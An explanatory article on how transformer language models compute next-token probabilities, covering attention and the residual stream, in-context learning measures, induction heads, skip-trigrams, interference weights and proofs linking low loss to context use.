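# How transformers predict the next token, and what this shows about in-context learning

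## How a transformer predicts the next token, and two meanings of in-context learning

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token, or small unit of text, that could come next. Almost all large language models now in use are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. To train one, developers run it over a very large collection of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This is the only objective at this stage of training, yet the resulting model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have spent several years trying to find out what produces it.

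### From prompt to probability

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) is small and old, but later models keep its general design. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim et al., 2024) runs GPT-2 live in a web browser so that learners can follow a sentence through the model.

One of their examples begins "Data visualization empowers". The first step splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

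A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

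The plus signs mean that each layer adds its output to the stream, so the contributions of earlier layers stay there unless a later component adds a vector that cancels them. The MLP contributes $g(xW_{in})W_{out}$. The matrix $W_{in}$ maps the vector $x$ to a longer one, typically four times as long, a simple nonlinear function $g$ acts on each entry, and $W_{out}$ maps the result back to the original length. The smallest GPT-2 model repeats the attention and MLP steps through 12 layers, and the largest through 48.

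After the last layer comes the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by a token's column gives that token's logit, a raw score $z$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

Cho and colleagues built a display that shows the five most likely next tokens, which in one example include "visualize" at 73.27%, "create" at 15.69% and "see" at 6.55%. These probabilities were computed at a low temperature. Temperature is a number by which the software divides all the logits before applying the softmax. At a much higher temperature, the same three tokens have probabilities of 22.26%, 20.61% and 19.73%, so their order stays the same but they become almost equally likely. The software then picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text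 and runs the computation again.

During training the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. The cross-entropy loss at position $t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token which actually stood there:

$$L_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If the text had continued with "visualize", which had a probability of 73.27%, the loss would have been 0.31 nats; with "create", at 15.69%, it would have been 1.85. Researchers usually quote the average loss over many tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.10 nats per token for the smallest GPT-2 on a validation set of web text and 2.56 for the largest. Because losses are logarithms, this gap means that the largest model gave the correct token, on a geometric average,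 about 1.7 times the probability that the smallest one did (7.8% against 4.5%).

### Where a head attends and what it writes

The embedding, MLPs and unembedding each work on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything a model uses from earlier tokens must pass through attention, even if MLPs then do much of the processing.

Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in the smallest GPT-2. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. One head computes

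$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O.$$

The vector $x_i W_Q$ is the query of the current position, and $x_j W_K$ is the key of position $j$. Their dot product is large when the two match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query (64 in GPT-2), keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax then turns them into attention weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The restriction $j \le i$ prevents each position from attending to later tokens, since otherwise the model could copy the next token from the input during training. The head then averages the value vectors $x_j W_V$ with these weights, and $W_O$ maps the average back into the residual stream at position $i$.

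Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the formula contains two separable operations. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ occur only together and only in the weights $a_{ij}$, so this query-key part determines where a head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ also occur only as a product, and this output-value part determines what the head writes once it attends there. For example, if the token "powers" follows "em", a head whose query-key part favours the immediately preceding position could move information about "em" to the position of "powers", where later layers could use it to represent the verb "empowers". A head with the same attention pattern but a different output-value part would move different information from the same position.

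To illustrate the separation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice, saving all the attention weights from the first run and reusing them in the second. If the model has only attention layers, and normalisation is ignored, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. In ordinary models, MLPs break this linearity. The two parts of a head can also affect each other indirectly across layers, because later heads compute their queries and keys from vectors that already contain the output of earlier heads.

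Current models vary the details. Barez and colleagues list several changes, including Llama 3's grouped-query attention and DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts MLPs, which send each token through only some of many parallel networks. These designs save memory or computation but keep the residual stream, to which every component adds its output.

### The prediction as a sum

Because each component adds its output to the stream, the final vector at the last position is the token's embedding $e$ plus the outputs of all heads and all MLPs. Unembedding is a matrix multiplication, which can act on each term separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this to rewrite the whole prediction, leaving normalisation aside, as

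$$z = e\,W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_h W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m_\ell W_U,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $o_h$ the output of a head and $m_\ell$ the output of an MLP. For the smallest GPT-2 the sum has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Each term is a list of amounts by which one component raises or lowers the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

In mechanistic analysis, this lets a researcher find which of the 157 terms contributed more to the logit for "visualize" than to the logit for "create" in a single prediction, a technique called direct logit attribution. Comparing the two logits is more informative than looking at either alone, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The researcher can then work backwards to a circuit, a set of components and the connections through which they jointly produce a behaviour.

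Components can also affect the logits indirectly. A head in an early layer may contribute little to the logits itself but still be indispensable, because a later head depends on its output. The equation above also leaves out layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies before the unembedding. This step subtracts the mean of the final vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Since the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, each component affects how much every other component contributes to the logits. The scale and shift that follow are fixed, so they don't add to this interaction.

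Barez and colleagues treat the normalisation of a given input as a simple rescaling. With the divisor held at its actual value, the contributions add up to the logits. This method is much less reliable for predicting what would happen if a component were absent, because the divisor would then change too. Baroni and colleagues measured the discrepancy for the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 on 1,000 text sequences, and found that direct logit attribution missed the true direct effect by 49% of its average size. They then replaced the normalisation layers one by one with fixed linear maps, fine-tuning the model as they went, and the error fell to zero, as the algebra requires.

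That repair raised the loss on web text only slightly, by about 0.03 nats for the largest GPT-2 compared with a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. On The Pile, a broader text collection, however, a tiny number of sequences raised the altered model's mean loss to 130 nats, although its median loss hardly changed. For an unmodified model, then, the additive picture is a good guide to which components to examine, but those components still need to be tested.

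### Two meanings of in-context learning

The literature uses "in-context learning" for two different quantities, and much of the disagreement over mechanisms goes back to this.

One usage concerns ordinary text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) tracked loss at each position of a 1,024-token context and found that, for a model of fixed size, it falls roughly as a power law: the more text precedes a token, the better the prediction. Larger models did steadily better at every position except the first, where there is no context to use. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, condensed such curves into one number, the loss at the 50th token compared with the loss at the 500th. They called the choice of positions somewhat arbitrary. The 500th token lies near the end of a 512-token context, while by the 50th a model has enough text to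 establish basic matters such as the language and the type of document. Other positions, they reported, led to the same conclusions. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave this number the name token-loss difference and the sign that is now convenient:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

A positive value means the model predicts better later in the text. For example, a difference of 0.4 nats would mean that the correct token's probability is, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

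The token-loss difference has the advantage of not requiring a choice of task, but it depends on the text as well as the model. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the observation that uncertainty about the next token, given the preceding $n$ tokens, cannot rise on average as $n$ grows. It then hypothesizes that this uncertainty falls as a power law towards a floor. Some of the decline in loss therefore reflects the structure of language, so the token-loss difference is most informative when it compares models on the same text. It also doesn't change when an improvement lowers the loss by the same amount at both positions.

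The other meaning of in-context learning concerns tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, used the term for prompting a model with demonstrations, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. Each demonstration is an input with its correct output. The usual measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of new cases the model gets right. The setting is called one-shot if the prompt has one demonstration, and zero-shot if it has an instruction but no demonstrations.

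Few-shot accuracy has its own weakness, because it includes whatever the model could already do without demonstrations. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no demonstrations, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so most of the final score did not come from the demonstrations. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a looped one, which passes the text through the same layers more than once. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the looped model scored higher at every number of demonstrations, but the ordinary model gained more from added demonstrations and had almost caught up by eight.

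Researchers disagree about whether either quantity should be called "learning". Olsson and colleagues note that a model might acquire a new ability from its prompt, or might only locate one it already acquired in training. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) takes the most inclusive view and counts any case in which context substantially lowers the loss on later predictions, including few-shot learning. This definition is coherent, but it does not imply that a single mechanism explains every case, so the narrower terms are safer for research on mechanisms.

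Few-shot tasks also differ in whether the answer appears in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts. In "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" the rule is to repeat the first word of each list, so the answer is "pen", which is already in the prompt. This makes the task extractive. In "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" the answer is "Cairo", which is not in the prompt. The examples indicate which relation to apply, but the fact itself has to come from the model's weights. Tasks like this are called abstractive, and a model cannot solve them by copying a token from the context.

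Even in tasks meant to require a new answer, a model can sometimes succeed by copying. If a task has only a few possible answers, the right one will often appear among the demonstrations by chance. Şahin and colleagues tested this effect in a conventionally trained model with one billion parameters, using 34 abstractive tasks and five demonstrations per prompt. Average accuracy was 20.6% with ordinary prompts and 15.1% when they allowed only demonstrations whose answers differed from the correct one. About a quarter of the model's apparent ability to produce new answers therefore depended on having the correct answer in the prompt.

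Copying matters even more in ordinary text. Of the 41.7 billion tokens on which Şahin and colleagues trained their models, 31.7% completed a two-token sequence that had already occurred in the same context window. A model that only became better at repeating such sequences could improve its token-loss difference considerably and still be unable to handle the example with Greece, China and Egypt.

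In-context learning in one sense can therefore change with little change in the other, and experiments show that this happens. Olsson and colleagues had treated the two senses as broad and close views of related things, because general loss correlates on average with task performance. Yin and Steinhardt measured both in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters while disabling selected attention heads. The heads that mattered most for few-shot accuracy had little effect on the token-loss difference, and heads that copy earlier sequences showed the opposite pattern, so explaining one of these quantities does not by itself explain the other.

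### Ablation and activation patching

Disabling a component in this way is called ablation. The researcher removes the component's contribution, runs the rest of the model, and records what changes. Yin and Steinhardt replace a chosen head's output with its average across their collection of tasks, then compare the drop in few-shot accuracy with the drop from doing the same to randomly chosen heads. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that later layers typically did not encounter zero in training, so some of the damage may come from giving them an unfamiliar input. The paper favors substituting the component's output on another, randomly drawn text, which is a value that really occurs. An ablation can also understate a component's role because later components sometimes compensate for the loss, as Ferrando and colleagues point out.

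Activation patching replaces an activation inside the model with one saved from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual case, in which the saved activation comes from a different prompt. The two prompts should differ as little as possible. The documentation of *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such experiments, uses "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is", which differ in one word, so any effect of the patch must come from that word. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, replacing the output of a single MLP with its output from another run changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France", which is evidence that this output carried the information that decided between the two. Patching an activation from a corrupted prompt into an intact run tests whether the answer depends on what the component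 normally supplies, while patching an intact activation into a corrupted run tests whether that component alone can restore the answer.

With these tools, researchers have proposed two main candidate mechanisms. Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and function vectors are compact internal representations of a task. Researchers need evidence to establish which internal mechanisms use earlier tokens to improve predictions, and whether the same mechanism both repeats a phrase from the previous page and produces the answer "Cairo".

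## Reading the weights of one-layer and two-layer models

The most direct evidence about a mechanism comes from the weights. If researchers can multiply them out into a rule about tokens, they can see what the model would do with any text, without choosing prompts first. Elhage and colleagues did this in 2021 for transformers small enough to keep the multiplication manageable. Their models had zero, one or two layers, each with attention but no MLP. Most had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, like the smallest GPT-2.

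A reader can't interpret an individual entry of a matrix such as $W_V$. But if we hold the attention weights fixed, we can multiply out the rest of the model into a table whose rows and columns correspond to tokens. Entries in this table are easy to interpret, such as the one in the row for "Barack" and the column for "Obama".

### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

A model with no layers passes the embedding of the current token to the unembedding. Its logits are a row of the table $W_E W_U$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. It gets no information from other positions, so the best it can do is store bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. It gives "Obama" the same score after "Barack" in every document, so it has no in-context learning in either sense. The embedding also contributes a term $W_E W_U$ to the logits of every larger transformer. Elhage and colleagues found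 that this term often holds bigrams that more general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack Obama".

With one attention layer, the logits at position $i$ become

$$z_i = t_i W_E W_U + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\; t_j\, W_E W^h_V W^h_O W_U,$$

where $t_j$ is a vector with a one in the entry for the token at position $j$ and zeros everywhere else. The product $W_E W_V W_O W_U$ is again a table of tokens against tokens. It gives the amount by which full attention to one token would raise or lower the logit of every other. A second table, $W_E W_Q W_K^\top W_E^\top$, gives the score that determines how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one, apart from effects of position. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries.

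Combining one entry from each table gives a three-token pattern, which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. If A occurred somewhere earlier and B is the current token, the head raises the logit of C. In one of their examples, A is "Israel", B is "K" and C is "nes", since "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. For example, the tokeniser treats the name "Ralph" as a single token after a space, but splits it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Elhage and colleagues count this as a very primitive form of in-context learning, since the earlier text changes the prediction.

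Splitting the pattern over two tables forces errors. What a head writes depends on the token it attends to, and the current token only determines how much of it the head writes. Suppose a head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at", and that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay". The head then makes these contributions:

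| Earlier and current token | added to "mind" | added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep ... in | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| keep ... at | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The head cannot promote "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" without also promoting "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Other components can reduce some of these errors, for example if the bigram table makes "bay" less likely after "in" everywhere. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. They follow directly from how the model stores its patterns, though they would seem inexplicable to someone who saw only its outputs.

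Skip-trigrams only approximate a one-layer model, because a head's attention weights sum to one, so a strong match with one token takes attention away from the others. Suppose each text consists of "hot" or "cold", then "wet" or "dry", then "so", and the next token is "yes" after "hot wet so" and "cold dry so", and "no" after the other two. No single earlier word helps predict the answer, and adding up skip-trigrams cannot solve the task, but two heads in one layer can. The first attends to "cold" if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to "wet" or "dry" and writes the answer that is right after "hot". The second does the same with "hot" and "cold" swapped. To know what a table entry does in practice, a researcher therefore has to know which other tokens compete for the head's attention.

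### The eigenvalue test for copying

The output-value table has billions of entries, too many for anyone to read, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to detect copying heads automatically. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which the vector is multiplied. In this table an eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attention to the combination raises the logits of the same combination, as when a group of plural nouns all make one another more likely. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but in a one-layer model 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive ones.

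The calculation takes little compute despite the size of the table, because for two matrices $A$ and $B$, the products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. It is therefore enough to analyse the 64-by-64 matrix $W_O W_U W_E W_V$.

The test can mislead, however. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix for a two-token vocabulary can have eigenvalues of 1 and 2, both positive, even though attention to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues sum to the same total as the diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on its own logit. Positive eigenvalues therefore show that tokens raise their own logits on average, but individual tokens can be exceptions. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. The diagonal entries and their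 inspection of the tables also suggested copying.

### Three kinds of composition

In a model with two layers, the heads of the second layer read a residual stream that already contains the output of the first. Demidov and Goswami (2024), in *Induction*, distinguish the ways in which heads can combine by the matrix through which the later head reads the earlier one's output:

- In Q-composition it reads through $W_Q$, so the earlier head changes what the current position matches against.
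- In K-composition it reads through $W_K$, so the earlier head changes which positions provide a match.
- In V-composition it reads through $W_V$, so the earlier head changes what information the later one moves.

V-composition makes two heads behave like one longer-range head. For example, if both attend to the previous token, together they carry information from two positions back. To test whether their two-layer model relied on such pairs, Elhage and colleagues reused saved attention weights and removed every contribution that had passed through two heads in succession. The effect on the loss was small, so for this model they studied how heads change one another's attention instead.

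To find the heads involved, they multiplied the output-value matrix of each first-layer head by the query-key matrix of each second-layer head, and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors. The product is large relative to the factors if the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to. In their original diagram, the only significant connections were K-composition between one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads.

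That diagram contained an error, which they later corrected. To compute the size of a product, their software had swapped $AB$ for $BA$, a shortcut that works for eigenvalues but not for size. The corrected diagram still shows the main connection, but two of the second-layer heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism in this model is therefore somewhat more complex than the minimal version that follows.

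### How an induction head works

In the invented context "foil pen cup foil", with one token per word, an induction head should predict "pen", because "pen" came after "foil" the first time.

First, a previous-token head in layer one attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream, in directions that the current token's embedding does not use. The copied identity works as a label. The position of "pen" now holds both "pen" and the label "comes after foil". Likewise, "cup" is labeled "comes after pen", and the final "foil" is labeled "comes after cup".

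The induction head is in layer two. At the final position, its query comes from the current token, "foil". Its keys come from the labels, so the best match is the position of "pen", whose label contains "foil". The head attends to that position, and its output-value part raises the logit of "pen".

Suppose the match score is 4 at "pen" and 0 at the other three positions, including the current one. The attention weight on "pen" is

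$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 3e^0} = \frac{54.6}{57.6} \approx 0.95.$$

If full attention to a token would add 5 to its logit, the head adds about 4.74 to the logit of "pen". The remaining attention adds 0.17 to "foil" and 0.09 to "cup", which is too little to matter. How much this changes the probability of "pen" depends on the rest of the model. An increase of $x$ in a logit multiplies the token's odds by $e^x$, here about 114. If the other components alone would give "pen" a probability of 1%, the head raises its odds from 1:99 to about 1.16:1, a probability of 54%. If "pen" does come next, the loss falls from 4.61 nats to 0.62.

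In a longer text, with 999 competing positions instead of three, the same match score of 4 would give an attention weight of only 5%, and the score would have to be nearly 10 to bring the weight back to 95%. If "foil" had occurred several times with different successors, the head would divide its attention among them, and its output would resemble a smoothed count of what had followed "foil" so far. When there is no earlier occurrence, the induction heads in the two-layer model attend to a special token at the start of the text and write almost nothing.

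A skip-trigram head can copy a token only where its stored statistics make that token plausible, but an induction head does not depend on which tokens usually go together. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about language are useless. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token, as the mechanism predicts.

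The researchers also checked this explanation against the weights. If it is right, the output-value table should have mostly positive eigenvalues, because the head copies. So should the query-key table along the path through the previous-token head, because a token has to match the label that carries its own name. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but this did not guarantee the result, because they had selected for the size of the connection, and a large connection could have had negative eigenvalues.

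This mechanism can repeat a phrase, but it fails on the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The current token is the colon, and "Athens" and "Beijing" followed the earlier colons, so a literal induction head would raise the logits of two wrong answers.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

In the first layer of a standard transformer, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its position number. The key at "pen" is the same whether the word before it was "foil" or "cup", so no head in that layer can pick out a "pen" that follows "foil". *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers are enough, even with one head each and no MLPs. Its construction follows the same steps as above, with a first layer that stores each token with the one before it.

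One might still hope that a single layer with many heads could find some way round, perhaps by giving different heads different positions to watch. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that this requires a model whose size grows with the length of the text. If $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $n$ the length of the input, then a one-layer transformer that always gets the task right must satisfy

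$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c > 0$. A two-layer transformer can do it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, Bob wants to know one of them, and only Alice may send a message. Since she doesn't know which bit he wants, she has to send at least $k$ bits. The transformer's input sequence contains Alice's bits, each preceded by a symbol from Bob, who puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before the others. The sequence ends with another question mark. The correct induction prediction is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

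In one attention layer, the output at the last position is computed from sums over all earlier positions, and each position contributes independently of its neighbours. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits and send Bob the totals, using a number of bits proportional to $hmp$. Bob can then add the remaining contributions and compute the answer. If $hmp$ were too small, Alice's message would be shorter than $k$ bits, which is too short to carry the information Bob needs. This argument fails with two layers because the first layer can write Bob's symbols into the positions of Alice's bits, so her totals depend on symbols she cannot see.

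The theorem concerns very long inputs and places little restriction on models of ordinary size. For 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product $hmp$ is 147,456, far more than the 1,024 tokens of GPT-2's context, so the bound doesn't exclude a one-layer model with those dimensions. Any one-layer solution would need capacity in proportion to the length of the text, and the theorem doesn't show that training would find one. Sanford and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were difficult to train on the task while two-layer ones learned it.

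### Interference weights

Elhage and colleagues found interesting skip-trigrams by searching their tables for the largest entries. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, August 2026) shows that this method can be misleading even in a one-layer model. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a transformer with 2.9 million parameters, four heads, an MLP and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation so that the multiplication would be exact. They also replaced the MLP with a transcoder, because single MLP neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder is a wider network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from 4,096 features, few of which are active at once.

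They then multiplied everything out into about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, more than a hundred times the number of original parameters. With so few parameters, the model cannot set these weights independently. Its 4,096 tokens share a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so their vectors overlap, which researchers call superposition. When training adjusts a token's vector to get one connection right, the token's connections to thousands of other tokens change too. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as the direct weights that are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

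In one example, the model has read "ACETYLCHOLINE" up to the token "IN" and should predict "E". Each route to the logits gives its highest score to a wrong token: " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP. Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three, so it has the highest total when the model adds them up. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" alone is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

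To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues scored them in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p_j$ the probability that the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the text. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other components have already made its target very unlikely. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is absent:

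$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\!\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is one if $j$ is the token that actually comes next and zero otherwise.

Suppose a weight adds 2 to a token's logit, and the model gives that token a probability of 1%. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.009 nats when the token is wrong and raises it by 1.99 nats when the token is right. The weight therefore reduces the average loss if the token is right more than about once in 230 cases. A weight that raises the logit of "utions" after "IN" is harmful because that token is never right there.

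The size of a weight was a poor guide to its importance, because helpful and harmful weights turned up at every magnitude. Size was sometimes a good guide, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were on the bytes that begin Chinese characters and were very helpful. Effectiveness was more reliable. For "IN", the correct "E" ranked second by effectiveness, after "T", and "utions" scored around a thousand times lower than the best ones. Across the model, the most effective weights in the sample that Turner and colleagues checked were all helpful, while helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range.

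Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, while the original model had only 2.9 million parameters. Better scoring would probably not help much, because nearly half of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness. But Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, which would leave around 8 million to interpret. They suspect that the way forward is to describe the model in units other than single tokens, such as groups of tokens that behave alike.

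The results also show that reading the weights can involve running the model on a lot of text. Measuring effectiveness took 537 million tokens, and estimating helpfulness for a sample of weights took a billion. The earlier one-layer models fit about 65 tokens into each dimension of the residual stream, compared with 16 here, so there is little reason to expect less interference in them. Their individual skip-trigrams need the same check against data. The evidence for the induction mechanism is stronger because it comes from the overall structure of the matrices and from behaviour on random tokens.

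### Larger models

Reading the weights can establish an exact mechanism in the model studied. The method is hard to extend to larger models, first of all because of MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP's nonlinear function prevents the weight matrices on either side of it from being multiplied together. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 3, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If two tokens each contribute 2, the neuron outputs 0 when only one is present and 1 when both are. A table with one entry per token cannot express this. Many attention heads also take MLP outputs as input, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that their method can explain less than one-third of the parameters.

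Depth is a separate problem, because each added layer multiplies the paths by which information can reach the logits. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 169 paths: the direct one, 24 through a single head and 144 through two. With 12 such layers there are $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, even without MLPs and without counting the ways heads change one another's attention. The first layer of a deep model avoids this problem, since its input is still close to the plain embeddings. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) mentions a study that used only the first layer's query-key matrices in the smallest GPT-2 to explain how the model rejoins split words.

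A single head may not be the right unit of analysis. Goodfire, an interpretability company, breaks weight matrices into learned components that can span several heads. In its model, one pair of query and key components that attended to the previous token was spread across heads, so analysing heads one at a time could miss part of the mechanism.

Some of the method carries over to somewhat larger models. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three four-layer transformers with MLPs that predicted text character by character. Kundu had removed the embeddings and unembeddings and didn't allow Claude to run any part of the models. In all 15 attempts, Claude's answer included the induction head that Kundu had identified separately by running the complete models on repeated random characters. Claude found this head by analysing the query-key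 and output-value matrices and the K-composition between heads, which the instructions had not suggested. It also named some heads with very weak induction behaviour, and it overlooked the strongest previous-token head in one model because it assumed that such heads are always in the first layer.

Claude answered "English" every time it was asked what language the models had learned from, although one had trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. In the study that Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts on different networks, so the language can sometimes be identified. But researchers already knew the form of the circuit that Claude did find, and finding it in the weights doesn't show how much it contributes on real text. Elhage and colleagues also claimed that induction heads are a central driver of in-context learning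 in models of all sizes, and that claim therefore needed a different kind of evidence.

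## Proofs about next-token loss and counting within the context

Elhage and colleagues found the induction mechanism by examining the weights of particular small models, which is weak evidence about larger ones. A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, whatever its size. Some proofs about in-context learning establish that any model with low enough loss must use its context, but not how it does so. Others specify weights that implement a particular mechanism, which shows that a transformer could work this way, but not that training would make it do so.

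### Why low loss requires using the context

In a simple example, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one that does so with probability 0.1. For each training sequence, someone picks one at random and tosses it many times, and a model has to predict each toss from the ones before.

On the first toss the best prediction is 0.5, with a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. If that toss comes up heads, there is now a 90% chance that it was the coin that favours heads, so the best probability for a second heads is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The expected loss on the second toss is therefore

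$$-0.82 \ln 0.82 - 0.18 \ln 0.18 = 0.471.$$

By symmetry, the same holds after tails. The expected loss is 0.408 on the third toss and approaches 0.325 as the tosses continue, which is the expected loss for someone who knows which coin it is. A model that ignored the earlier tosses would have an expected loss of at least 0.693 at every position.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, turn this into a general argument. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the training sequences and $p$ the model's predictions. The expected loss at position $\ell$ and the lowest value it can take are

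$$c_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(x_\ell \mid x_1,\dots,x_{\ell-1})\right], \qquad h_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln q(x_\ell \mid x_1,\dots,x_{\ell-1})\right].$$

The training loss is the sum of the $c_\ell$, and each $c_\ell$ is at least $h_\ell$, with equality only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. Since no position can go below its minimum $h_\ell$ to offset a poor prediction elsewhere, the total is lowest only when every position reaches its minimum. If a model's total loss over a sequence is within 1 nat of the lowest possible total, its loss at each position is therefore within 1 nat of the minimum there.

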